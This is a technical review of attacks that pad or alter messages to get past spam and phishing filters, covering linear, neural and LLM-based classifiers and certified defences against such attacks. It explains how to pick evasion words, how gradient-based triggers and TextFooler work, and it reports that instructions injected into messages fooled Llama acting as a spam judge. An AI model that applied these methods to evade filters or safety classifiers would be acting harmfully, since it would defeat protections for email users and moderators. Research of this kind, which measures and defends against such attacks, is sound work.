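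Suppose the toy filter also has weights for three pairs of neighbouring words: −0.8 for "thanks for", −0.1 for "for the" and −1.2 for "the meeting". Adding "meeting thanks" to "claim prize" gives a score of 0.92, and the filter blocks the message. Adding "thanks for the meeting" gives −1.18, and the message gets through, because the sentence contains the same two good words plus the three good pairs.

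Spammers were already pasting passages when these filters were new. Yerazunis describes spam that opened with a page or two of apparently innocent email, or with a news report copied word for word. Slides by Graham-Cumming (2003) show a news passage placed inside a bogus HTML tag. A pasted passage can quickly stop fooling filters. The company Habeas licensed a short copyrighted poem to senders who agreed to follow its rules for email, and spammers copied the poem. In one stream of mail that Yerazunis tested, the poem went from a sign of legitimate mail to a sign of spam in less than a week.

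Inserting words in the middle of a message can remove phrases the classifier relies on, which appending words can't do. Putting four words between "claim" and "prize" moves them too far apart to share a five-word window, so every phrase containing both disappears. This doesn't affect a bag of words, because insertion can't remove single words. A filter that uses only word pairs is particularly exposed, since a spammer who can hide the inserted words from the reader could break up every pair in the original message.

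### SpamBayes and CRM114 under the same attack

Wittel and Wu's padding experiment is the only direct comparison here between a filter that scores single words (SpamBayes) and one that scores phrases (CRM114). They trained both on messages drawn from 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate emails, and made 1,000 padded copies of one advertisement for each number of added words. CRM114 blocked every copy. The table gives the results for SpamBayes, which rated the copies not counted there as unsure.

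| Words added | Dictionary words, rated spam | Dictionary words, rated legitimate | Common words, rated spam | Common words, rated legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 25 | 937 | 0 | 772 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 829 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little: with 100 common words, it still rated 735 copies legitimate.

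CRM114 may have succeeded because loose words form few phrases that it has learned. But only CRM114 was trained just on its errors, and that difference could also matter a great deal. When Yerazunis switched a phrase filter from training on everything to training only on its errors, its mistakes fell from 149 to 69, a bigger improvement than he got by replacing single words with phrases.

The filters also combine evidence differently. Unlike SpamBayes, CRM114 uses every feature, but it pulls each one strongly towards neutral. *CRM114 versus Mr. X* (Assis, Yerazunis and colleagues, 2005) describes a version in which no feature can have a spam probability below 0.4375 or above 0.5625, which limits each feature's weight to about 0.25 in either direction. This cap would make added words less effective even in a filter that ignored word order.

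SpamBayes users objected to more than the lack of headers. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, notes that the spam and the legitimate mail came from different collections. Wittel and Wu had also removed spammy words from their list of common words, which made the remaining words more effective as padding. In the same mailing-list thread, Epler (2004) looked up 100 common English words in his own filter's database. Some were strong signs of spam and few were more than weak signs of legitimate mail, so he doubted that adding them would get spam past his filter.

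A better test would change only the program's features. Peters (2002), in *Spam at hackers conference*, had already posted a patch that did something close to that by making SpamBayes generate and score CRM114's features. The test should also include copied passages, which Wittel and Wu did not try and which ought to be more effective than loose words against a phrase filter.

### Trees, kernels and neural networks

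A decision tree captures combinations of words through the order of its tests. Suppose a tree first checks for "prize" and passes any message without it. If "prize" is present, the tree checks for "meeting" and blocks the message unless it finds that word too. Adding "meeting" therefore gets a blocked message through, however much other evidence of spam it contains. Words such as "attached" and "thanks" have no effect because the tree never checks for them.

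A support vector machine can take in all pairs without listing them by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are. Training gives some of the labelled messages a weight, and a new message's score depends on its similarity to each of them. If two messages share *n* words, one common choice is

$$K=(1+n)^2=1+2n+n^2$$

The squared term rises with the number of pairs of words that two messages share. The similarity between "claim prize" and a training spam containing both words is 9, and padding doesn't change it. But adding "meeting", "attached" and "thanks" one at a time raises the similarity to a legitimate message containing all three from 1 to 4, then 9, then 16. Each word adds more than the last, so here the interactions help the attacker, who gains more if he takes his good words from the same legitimate email.

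The Gaussian kernel, another common choice, reduces the similarity between two messages for every word that one has and the other lacks. If each difference reduces it by about 10%, adding 30 words that don't occur in a training spam reduces the similarity to that spam to about a twentieth of what it was. Even neutral words can therefore weaken the evidence of spam. They also reduce the similarity to legitimate messages, so the score moves towards a constant, and the classification of a heavily padded message may depend on which side of the threshold that constant lies.

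Some kernels compare strings of letters instead of whole words. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, use this approach against altered spellings, since "pr1ze" shares most of its letters with "prize". Their classifier is linear in the strings, so it can give some of them negative weights, and added text containing those strings would still lower the score.

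In a neural network, an added word can switch off evidence as well as outweigh it. Let each word's variable be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and suppose that one unit in the network computes

$$\max(0,\;\text{claim}+\text{prize}-1-2\cdot\text{meeting})$$

The unit outputs 1 for "claim prize" and 0 for "claim prize meeting". If the rest of the network relies on this unit to recognise the spam, adding "meeting" removes that evidence completely. A network trained on different mail could equally learn a unit that responds to "prize" and "meeting" together, as the toy filter's interaction does.

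### Interactions with and without good words

Added words can help a spammer only if they can lower the message's spam score. This is a separate question from whether the model reads words in combination.

| | Some added words lower the score | No added word lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per word | The original toy filter | The toy filter with its negative weights set to 0 |
| Words in combination | The decision tree that passes "prize" with "meeting" | A filter that adds 3 points when "claim" and "prize" occur together and gives no other points |

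With a threshold of 0, the filter in the bottom right corner blocks every message that contains both "claim" and "prize", whatever else the sender adds. It passes the school's note, which has no "claim", but it also passes spam that mentions only a prize. The decision tree also has an interaction, but a single word can fool it.

For a filter with weights for words and pairs, the exact condition is that every word *k* satisfies

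$$w_k+\sum_j\min(0,\,w_{kj})\;\ge\;0$$

The sum describes the worst case, a message that contains every word whose pair with *k* has a negative weight and no word whose pair with *k* has a positive weight. The toy filter with the added interaction fails this test because "meeting" still has a weight of −2.30. The pair of "meeting" and "prize" cancels that weight in messages that contain "prize", but the message "claim meeting" gets through the filter as easily as before.

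Phrases could help a monotone filter make fewer errors. With single words as features, such a filter can't block a spam message and pass a legitimate one that contains all the same words, but with phrases it may be able to. A school's letter might say that parents can claim travel costs for the prize ceremony. The letter contains "claim" and "prize" but not "claim your prize". If that phrase has a positive weight and no feature has a negative one, the filter will still block a spammer's advertisement after he pastes the school's whole letter below it. He would have to change the phrase itself, by inserting words or altering its spelling.

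## Do neural networks and language models withstand added words?

Added words can fool neural networks too. Xie and colleagues fooled several networks almost every time by adding five words chosen on the naive Bayes principle. It is less clear whether such models are harder to fool than a linear filter, because most experiments test only one kind of model, and those that compare several kinds usually misspell or replace words instead of adding them.

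A good word for the toy filter works on every message, but a model that uses context has no fixed weight for each word. The same word may lower one message's score and raise another's, so the attacker has to search for words that work.

### Searching without a list of weights

Suppose a filter consists of a single unit like the one in the last section,

$$\max(0,\;\text{claim}+\text{prize}-1-2\cdot\text{meeting})$$

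and blocks a message if the output is above 0. Sending the filter one word at a time, which would reveal the weights of a linear filter, is useless here. "Claim", "prize" and "meeting" each give an output of 0.

The attacker can instead measure a word's effect inside the message. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe a replace-one score, which compares the filter's output *F* before and after an unknown word takes the place of word *i*:

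$$R(x_i)=F(x_1,\ldots,x_i,\ldots,x_n)-F(x_1,\ldots,\text{unknown},\ldots,x_n)$$

In "claim prize", both words score 1, so misspelling either would get the message through. The attacker can look for words to add in a similar way, by inserting each candidate and checking whether the output falls. Adding "meeting" lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Testing one change at a time can still mislead an attacker. A unit that computes min(1, claim + prize) outputs 1 if either word is present. Replacing only "claim" or only "prize" changes nothing, so each word appears to have no effect, even though replacing both would switch the unit off. Many attacks are greedy: they make the single change that lowers the classifier's score most, keep it, and then test again on the altered message. A greedy attack gets stuck here because no single change helps.

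The search can also take many queries. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, greedily choosing five words to add at the end of a message takes 115,000 queries, while trying every sequence of five would take about 6 × 10²¹. If the attacker also searches for the best position, a 100-word message has 101 possible places for the first word alone. Lowd and Meek's First-N attack needed only one query per candidate word, and the resulting list worked on any message.

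An attacker who has the model's parameters can save most of these queries by using gradients. A neural network represents each word *w* as a list of numbers, $e_w$. The gradient at position *i*, written $g_i$, gives the rate at which the spam score changes as the numbers at that position change. If the attacker puts a placeholder word *p* there, replacing it with word *v* changes the score by approximately

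$$(e_v-e_p)\cdot g_i$$

One pass through the network gives $g_i$, which the attacker can use to estimate the effect of every word in the dictionary with simple arithmetic. Swapping a whole word is a large change, so the estimate may be poor. The program therefore tries the most promising words on the network and keeps the best one. For a linear filter, the estimate is exact, because the gradient is the list of weights and the formula gives the difference between the weights of *v* and *p*.

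To find a phrase that works on many messages, the attacker averages the estimate over a batch of spam. He starts with a few placeholder words and replaces them one by one until the phrase stops improving. He can reuse the phrase just as he would a list of good words, although he may have to keep its words in order.

### From distracting sentences to TextFooler

Researchers first tried many of these ideas outside spam filtering. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the passages given to question-answering systems. The sentence resembled the question but didn't change the answer. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

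In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to find short phrases that fool a model when added to many different inputs. One of their targets was a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, a trigger reduced accuracy from about 90% to less than 1%.

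TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, replaces words instead of adding them. It ranks the words in a text by how much the model's output changes without them, then replaces the most important ones with synonyms until the model's classification changes. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports results for BERT, a Google language model that researchers often fine-tune, or train further on labelled examples, to classify text. On one dataset, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 78% to 26%. Another attack, A2T, reduced it only to 58%, so accuracy under attack depends heavily on the attack.

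Attackers can also change letters. DeepWordBug (2018) picks out important words and makes small changes to their spelling. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on the Enron spam collection from 99% to 40%.

### Six neural spam filters

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural spam filters on email from SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007. One was a dense network, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional network (CNN) detected short patterns of neighbouring words. An LSTM processed the words in order while updating a memory, and a second LSTM added an attention layer. The last two were transformers, which are built mainly from attention layers. One of them was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that had already been trained on a large amount of general text.

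The main attacks on all six filters used single-word scores from the LSTM filter. The table shows each filter's accuracy, in percent, on the Enron mail.

| Filter | No attack | Words replaced with an unknown symbol | Words replaced with synonyms | Letters inserted | Legitimate sentence added to spam | Generated emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 98.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 32.2 |
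| CNN | 98.9 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 77.1 | | 39.5 |
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 96.3 | 64.4 | 98.4 | 45.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 79.9 | | 39.8 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 92.2 | 71.0 |

The table leaves out two figures for added sentences. The published figure for the CNN contradicts the paper's description of the results, and the paper reports identical results for two different attacks on the filter with an attention layer.

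Adding a legitimate sentence to spam is the closest of these to an added-word attack, and it did fairly little damage. The drop in accuracy understates the effect, because only the spam, about half of the mail, was changed. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 5 points, which means about another 10% of the spam got through. The experiment added only one sentence, so it doesn't show the effect of adding ten.

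Adding a spam-like sentence to legitimate mail lowered accuracy much more, to 56.0% for the transformer and 69.2% for the dense network. For these sentences, the filters behaved a little like monotone classifiers, in that spam-like text raised the spam score a lot and legitimate-looking text lowered it only slightly.

Replacing telling words with the filter's symbol for an unknown word worked much better than adding a sentence. A real spammer can't insert that symbol, but a misspelling outside the filter's vocabulary may have the same effect. Substituting synonyms made little difference, partly because many of the chosen words had none.

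When Hotoğlu and colleagues deleted words, choosing them by single-word scores lowered accuracy more than choosing them by replace-one scores, which measure each word's effect in context. This was true for all six filters. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 65% with single-word scores, but only to 97% with replace-one scores. This suggests that the filters still relied heavily on individual words, although they could have learned to use combinations.

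In a different kind of test, GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch, rather than disguising messages the filters would have caught. Five filters did worse on these emails than random guessing would have, which shows that filters trained on old Enron mail cope badly with a new kind of email. DistilBERT did best here, although it had been one of the two worst when words became unknown.

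Hotoğlu and colleagues report similar results on the other two collections. The attacks did less damage on TREC 2007, where they changed 0.3% of the words instead of 3%. None of the six filters was linear, so the experiment can't show whether neural filters are more robust than the linear filters Lowd and Meek attacked.

### Good words at the top of the message

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to detect spam, then attacked both with added words. They chose the words using an SVM, so the attack needed no access to either model. For the Enron mail, this method produced 11 words that occurred only in legitimate messages, including "kaminski" and "enrononline". They added these words to spam either as a list or in a sentence that made some sense.

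The table shows the percentage of Enron spam that the fully trained models missed.

| Position of the added text | GPT-2, list | BERT, list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Beginning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After the first sentence | 32.8 | 34.5 | 49.8 | 37.7 |
| After the second sentence | 25.0 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| After the third sentence | 10.2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
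| End | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Tang and Li attribute this to the models using earlier text to interpret later text. A simpler explanation is that the models received very little of each message, because the experiment limited every input to 32 tokens. The added sentence has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, which makes at least 34 tokens. If the program kept the first 32, as such programs normally do, neither model received any of the spam when the sentence came first. Each would have received only a sentence about Kaminski and EnronOnline, which it was reasonable to classify as legitimate.

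The limit would also explain why adding words at the end hardly worked, since the models would usually not have read them. The results for positions in between are harder to interpret, because the added text may have both counted as evidence and pushed some of the spam past the limit. Tang and Li could separate the two effects by repeating the test with the same amount of neutral text, or by letting the models read whole messages.

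The attack would work under either explanation, but the fix would differ. A designer could fix a filter that reads only the start of a message by having it read more, but a model that gives too much weight to the opening words would need different training.

There is little other evidence on how added words affect transformers. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a study in which substituted and inserted words reduced the confidence of BERT spam classifiers by up to 30%. Such a drop need not change the classification, since a message whose spam probability falls from 99% to 69% is still classified as spam if the threshold is 50%.

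Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, made a few preset changes to text messages and gave them to DistilBERT. They replaced some letters, added spaces and then appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." In the examples they show, DistilBERT still caught all the spam it had caught before the changes. One spam message that it had originally missed became easy to detect after the letter changes, perhaps because the model had learned to treat odd spellings as suspicious. Hummel and colleagues tested only a small set of messages and didn't choose the phrase for its effect on the model. A polite closing line is a weak attack even on many linear filters, so these results are little evidence of how well DistilBERT would detect spam padded with the most effective words available.

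### A linear filter and a transformer on the same emails

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*. They combined 82,255 emails from six public collections and trained two classifiers to recognise phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away money or passwords. One classifier was logistic regression on 20,000 words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the other was DistilBERT. They then tested both on 275 emails that earlier researchers had altered with TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two similar programs.

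Logistic regression was 98.6% accurate on ordinary mail, and DistilBERT was 99.0% accurate. Their accuracy on the altered emails was 64.0% and 63.6%, a difference of one email. Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that accuracy on ordinary mail doesn't predict robustness and that neither model was meaningfully more robust.

The separate error rates make the result harder to interpret.

| Test emails | Phishing caught, logistic regression | Phishing caught, DistilBERT | Legitimate mail passed, logistic regression | Legitimate mail passed, DistilBERT |
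|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Computer-generated phishing | 85.0% | 89.0% | | |
| Altered emails | 87.1% | 90.8% | 30.4% | 24.1% |

Most of the errors on the altered emails were false alarms. A classifier that labeled all 275 emails phishing would have scored 59%, not much less than either model. Both models caught slightly more of the altered phishing than of the computer-generated phishing, which nobody had altered to get past a filter.

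The altered emails came from a different source than the training mail, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi don't report how the models did on the same emails before the changes. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the emails were unfamiliar to the models, not because of the attack. The generated emails were also unfamiliar to the filters that Hotoğlu and colleagues tested.

The attack also wasn't tailored to either classifier. The earlier researchers had already changed the messages, so the test measures how well those messages fool new models. An attacker who could query each classifier might find one much easier to fool than the other.

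The two models made some different mistakes. Both misclassified 75 emails, logistic regression alone misclassified 24, and DistilBERT alone misclassified 25. Ahmed and Pourmoafi suggest combining such models, but even a perfect rule for choosing between their predictions would have been right on only 200 of the 275 emails, or 73%.

### Fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili

Transformers did much better than older models in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026), a study of smishing, or phishing by text message. The researchers collected 27,037 messages in English and Swahili and trained five classifiers. A random forest and XGBoost (a type of boosted trees) used word features. A third combined a CNN with an LSTM that read the text in both directions. The other two, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, were transformers pretrained on text in many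 languages.

The test used three kinds of attack, each at low, medium and high intensity. One used misspellings, invisible characters and look-alike letters, another moved spaces and punctuation, and the third translated key phrases from one language to the other. The table shows the share of its F1 score that each classifier lost at high intensity.

| Classifier | Altered characters | Altered spacing | Switched language |
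|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| CNN with LSTM | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% |

At low intensity, no classifier lost more than 6%, so the large differences appeared only with heavier editing.

Chiuseni and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the models divide text. The tree-based models used whole words as features, so changing a letter could remove a word's evidence completely. The transformers split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, some of which they may still recognise. For example, a model might split "pr1ze" into "pr", "1" and "ze" and learn that this combination often occurs in fraud. Training on many languages also helped the transformers recognise translated phrases, which a classifier based on word features treats as new.

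The attacks on the older models made changes throughout the message, while those on the transformers changed only the three, six or ten tokens that received the most attention. This difference probably didn't give the transformers an unfair advantage. In a preliminary test, the untargeted attacks lowered their F1 score by less than 3%, so Chiuseni and colleagues developed a more targeted attack for them.

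The small sample is a bigger problem. Only 356 of the messages were fraudulent, and about 71 of those were in the test set. A language model wrote the altered versions, which may not resemble what real fraudsters send. Some of the weakness may also be easy to fix. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that look-alike letters could be converted to ordinary ones before the message is classified, but they didn't test this.

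The two worst-hit classifiers were both nonlinear, so these results don't contradict the near tie between logistic regression and DistilBERT. A misspelling removes only one word's weight from a linear filter's score, but if a decision tree checks for that word near the top, the misspelling can send the message down a different branch.

Defences against substitutions may not protect against added words. For example, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) trains networks to react less when synonyms replace words, but a spammer who adds "meeting" leaves the original words in place. A transformer may recognise "pr1ze" as "prize" and still let "meeting" lower the message's spam score.

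### What a fair test would hold fixed

No study described here tests both a linear filter and a transformer against the same added-word attack with the same limit on added words. None seems to have been published by October 2026, although one may exist.

A fair test would train both filters on the same mail and set them to the same false positive rate. The attacker would choose words separately for each filter, from the same dictionary and with the same number of queries. Both filters would also have to process the whole message, so that padding couldn't succeed just by pushing the spam past a filter's input limit.

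Even then, the results for the two filters would not be quite comparable. An attacker who knows the weights of a linear filter can find the smallest number of good words exactly. With a transformer, he usually has to rely on a search that may miss the best words. If that search needs 40 words, the true minimum could be as low as 5, and the transformer might look more robust only because the search was poor.

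Researchers can reduce this problem by running several attacks on each model and reporting the most successful. The results for TextFooler and A2T show how much the choice of attack can matter. A model that withstands every attack tried may still be vulnerable to another.

### Language models as spam filters

A large language model simply asked whether a message is spam might be harder to fool with stray words typical of legitimate email, because it can detect that "meeting attached thanks" is unrelated to a prize offer in the rest of the message. The available tests support this only indirectly, since they mostly use reworded messages rather than added words.

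In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B on two collections of spam, altering only messages that the models had classified correctly. An earlier attack that used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases fooled the models at most 1% of the time. In another attack, a separate language model guided the rewriting, and the attacker saw only the tested models' verdicts. This attack got between 25% and 52% of the spam past GPT-4o and between 61% and 75% past Llama.

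The top figures for Llama are probably too high. Sultana and colleagues found that many of the successful messages in that test were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, but the program that checked whether the meaning had survived still gave them high scores. Getting such a message through doesn't help the spammer if the sales pitch is gone.

They also tested added text that gives the model instructions instead of evidence. This worked on less than 1% of the spam with GPT-4o, but with Llama it worked on 38% of the spam in one collection and 67% in the other. A linear filter can't follow instructions, so it would give these words their usual weights.

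Graham had expected rewriting to take spammers too much effort, but with GPT-4o it cost only 1.5 to 7 cents per message, and a spammer can send one successful version to many people. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but the programs that do the rewriting are improving too. Developers also use classifiers to screen what people send to language models and what the models write back, and people try to evade those classifiers too.

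## How many added words can a classifier be proved to withstand?

A filter that withstands some attacks can still fail against others. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) attacked a neural spam filter trained partly on deliberately altered inputs. Before the attacks, it classified 97% of 200 SpamAssassin messages correctly. Two attacks that both insert and replace words left its accuracy at 96%, but TextFooler, which only replaces words, cut it to 51%.

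Sometimes a classifier withstands an attack only because the attack is slow. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failed attack. On long satirical news articles, one attack timed out on every article against both defended classifiers, so their accuracy under attack was the same as their accuracy without one.

A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular attack. It is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the verdict on a given message. A method's failure to certify a message doesn't mean that such a change exists.

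### An exact answer for linear filters

The rule for finding the fewest good words also gives a certificate. Let *M* be the margin of a blocked message, and sort the good words that it doesn't yet contain by strength, so that $w_{(1)}$ is the most negative weight. The filter withstands every set of *k* added words exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}|w_{(i)}|<M$$

Getting "claim prize" past the toy filter took three good words, so adding any two distinct words from the filter's vocabulary to that message won't fool it. Sorting the weights is quick even for a filter with hundreds of thousands of words.

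Getting the median blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters takes at least eight added words for naive Bayes and at least two for logistic regression. The naive Bayes filter is therefore proved to block that message even after seven added words, and the logistic regression filter after one. These limits are calculated from the strongest good word alone, so the exact limits, which require the full list of weights, may be higher.

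The calculation assumes that the filter records only whether a word is present. If the toy filter counted repeats, a second "meeting" would lower the score of "claim prize" to 0, and the message would get through with two added words. The certifier also has to know the whole vocabulary, including any phrases that have their own weights. The certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, so it no longer holds after the filter is retrained.

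The guarantee also covers only added words. If a spammer replaces "prize" with "meeting", the message scores −0.69 and gets past the filter, even though the filter withstands any two words added to the same message.

### Why neural networks allow only bounds

Sorting works because a word has the same effect whatever else is in the message. In a neural network, a word's effect may depend on the other words, so an exact answer can require checking every combination of changes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, estimate that checking a malware detector this way against edits to 128 bytes would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries. Researchers instead calculate a number of changes that certainly can't alter the verdict, though the true limit may be much higher.

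Interval bounds are one way to do this for substitutions. The designer lists the allowed replacements for each word and works out the range of numbers they could feed into the network. The program then calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible spam score is still above the threshold, no combination of the listed replacements gets the message through. A message with 20 words that each have two replacements has about 3.5 billion versions, and one calculation covers them all.

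The ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network represents "prize" as 3.0 and its replacements "award" and "gift" as 2.5 and 1.8. One unit outputs this number *p*, another outputs 5 − *p*, and the score is their sum, which is always 5. The interval method gives the first unit a range of 1.8 to 3.0 and the second a range of 2.0 to 3.2, so it puts the score between 3.8 and 6.2. If the threshold is 4, the method can't certify the message, even though no replacement changes the score. The method ignores that both units depend on the same word, and such errors can build up from layer to layer.

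Bouri and Saoud say that interval methods take a lot of computation and are overly conservative. They instead bound how quickly each output can change as each input changes, and train the network to keep those bounds small. On IMDB film reviews they report a certified accuracy of 84.3%, about 16.7% higher than with interval bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier gets right with a certificate of the required size. They also point out that most certified defences unrealistically assume the designer knows the attacker's list of synonyms.

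None of this covers adding "meeting" to the start of a message. The new word shifts every later word by one place, so the ranges calculated for each position no longer apply.

### A vote among shortened copies

Randomised smoothing can handle added words, and it works with any classifier. It makes many copies of a message, deletes each word from each copy with probability *p*, and runs an ordinary classifier on what remains. The final label is the one that most copies receive.

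Suppose that a share *μ* of the shortened copies of a spam message count as spam, and that the spammer adds *r* words. In any one copy, all *r* added words disappear with probability $p^r$. When that happens, what remains is just a randomly shortened copy of the original message, so it counts as spam with probability *μ*. The new share of spam votes, *μ′*, therefore satisfies

$$\mu'\ge p^r\mu$$

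The message stays blocked if the right side is above one half, which means that

$$r<\frac{\ln(2\mu)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If the program deletes 90% of the words and 98% of the copies count as spam, the certificate covers six added words. A seventh would lower the guaranteed share of spam copies to 47%.

Even if every copy were classified as spam, the provable limit would be 6 added words at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to read. At these rates, a message of 228 words, the average in the SpamAssassin tests, shrinks to about 23, 11 and 2 words respectively.

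The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a copy counts as legitimate whenever any added word survives in it. Suppose the program deletes each word of "claim prize" with probability 0.5 and the toy filter classifies the resulting copies. Three of the four equally likely copies are spam. After the spammer adds "meeting", five of the eight are still spam, so the message stays blocked. But the formula guarantees only 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the votes, so it can't certify even one added word. No other deletion rate would help, because the message is too short.

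The same deletions can also certify replacements and removals. If the attacker may make any mixture of *r* insertions, deletions and substitutions, the condition for a filter with two classes becomes

$$p^r>\frac{3}{2}-\mu$$

This is stricter than the condition for additions alone, unless every copy votes the same way.

A designer who cares more about stopping spam than about protecting legitimate mail from attack can also lower the share of votes needed to block a message, as Huang and colleagues propose for malware. If 20% of the votes were enough, the limit at a deletion rate of 95% would rise from 13 added words to 31. But the filter would also block any legitimate message that looked like spam in more than a fifth of its copies.

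### Which methods cover insertions?

RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method, replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. Its certificates cover word substitutions, but they don't hold if an attacker inserts even one word. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones.

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) try to certify classifiers against word substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They treat each as a combination of moving words and changing the numbers that represent them, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. Huang and colleagues, who developed the competing CERT-ED, argue that the method doesn't protect against even one arbitrary insertion in a text of more than two words.

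Their objection rests on *Text-CRS*'s measure of reordering, which adds up how many places each word moves. If someone inserts a word at the start of a text with room for *n* words, an empty slot moves *n* − 1 places from the end to the start, where the new word fills it. The other *n* − 1 slots each move one place, for a total of 2(*n* − 1). The method can certify a total of at most *n*, so it can't cover this insertion when *n* is above 2. It can still cover some insertions, such as those that move few words, but a spammer can choose where to insert words.

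RS-Del introduced smoothing by deletion for detecting malware and reached a certified accuracy of 91% against edits to 128 bytes. CERT-ED adapts the method to text, and AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer messages. Adding words to a message therefore changes AdaptDel's deletion rate, which its proof has to account for.

The table gives results on 2,378 SpamAssassin messages. The underlying classifier, RoBERTa, is a neural language model similar to BERT and was 98.0% accurate without smoothing.

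| Method | Changes covered | Accuracy without attack | Edits certified | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 90% masked | Substitutions | 97.7% | 6 (median) | 13.9 seconds |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | All three kinds | 97.8% | 6 (median) | 3.3 seconds |
| CERT-ED, 95% deleted | All three kinds | 97.8% | 10 (median) | |
| CERT-ED, 99% deleted | All three kinds | 84.2% | 25 (median) | |
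| AdaptDel+ | All three kinds | 96.9% | 12.4 (mean) | 1.9 seconds |

Huang and colleagues compare the mean of 12.4 edits for AdaptDel+, the tuned version of AdaptDel, with 5.0 for CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%. Much of the difference may come from deleting more words, since CERT-ED reached a median of 10 at a rate of 95% with slightly better accuracy.

If a spammer only adds words, a message is certified against somewhat more changes than the table shows. By the two formulas, a message certified against exactly 25 edits of any kind is also certified against 36 or 37 additions. At a deletion rate of 95%, the increase is smaller, from 10 edits to 11 or 12 additions.

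The accuracy figures combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how much legitimate mail the filters blocked. The program can't check every possible shortened copy of a 228-word message, so it estimates the vote from a sample, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

That sample also makes the method slow. Each certificate took 5,000 runs of the classifier, 1,000 to choose the verdict and 4,000 to estimate the share of votes. At 1.9 seconds per message on an A100, a specialised AI chip, certifying a million messages a day would take about 22 chips running nonstop. A provider could skip the certificates in daily use, but it would still need the vote for every message.

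### When the attacker can add a paragraph

Lowd and Meek's attackers needed to add between 9 and 59 words if they could send test messages, and at least 112 if they couldn't. Those attacks were on linear filters, so the numbers don't predict how many words would fool a smoothed neural filter, but they do show how much padding a spammer might be willing to add. The certificates that reduce accuracy only slightly cover around ten edits, which is fewer than the number of words in many sentences.

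Deleting more words can't extend these guarantees to a whole added paragraph. At a deletion rate of 90%, an added 100-word paragraph disappears completely from only about one copy in 38,000. To certify a message against 100 added words by majority vote, the program would have to delete more than 99.3% of the words. The classifier would then have to recognise a 228-word spam message from fewer than two words on average.

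When an attacker adds more words than the certified number, the only evidence of protection comes from attacks that people have tried. When Huang and colleagues attacked spam filters with TextFooler, the ordinary RoBERTa filter's accuracy fell to 36%, while the smoothed one's stayed at 95%. But BAE-I, an attack that can insert words, left even the ordinary filter at 95%, so it was too weak to show whether smoothing helps against insertions. BAE-I looks for words that fit the surrounding text. None of the five attacks in the study appends a long passage of good words.

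A certificate for ten edits still rules out some attacks that take little effort, such as misspelling the three or four words that identify a message as spam. It is less useful against someone who rewrites freely. The people Ke and colleagues paid to disguise spam made nearly 48 edits per attempt.

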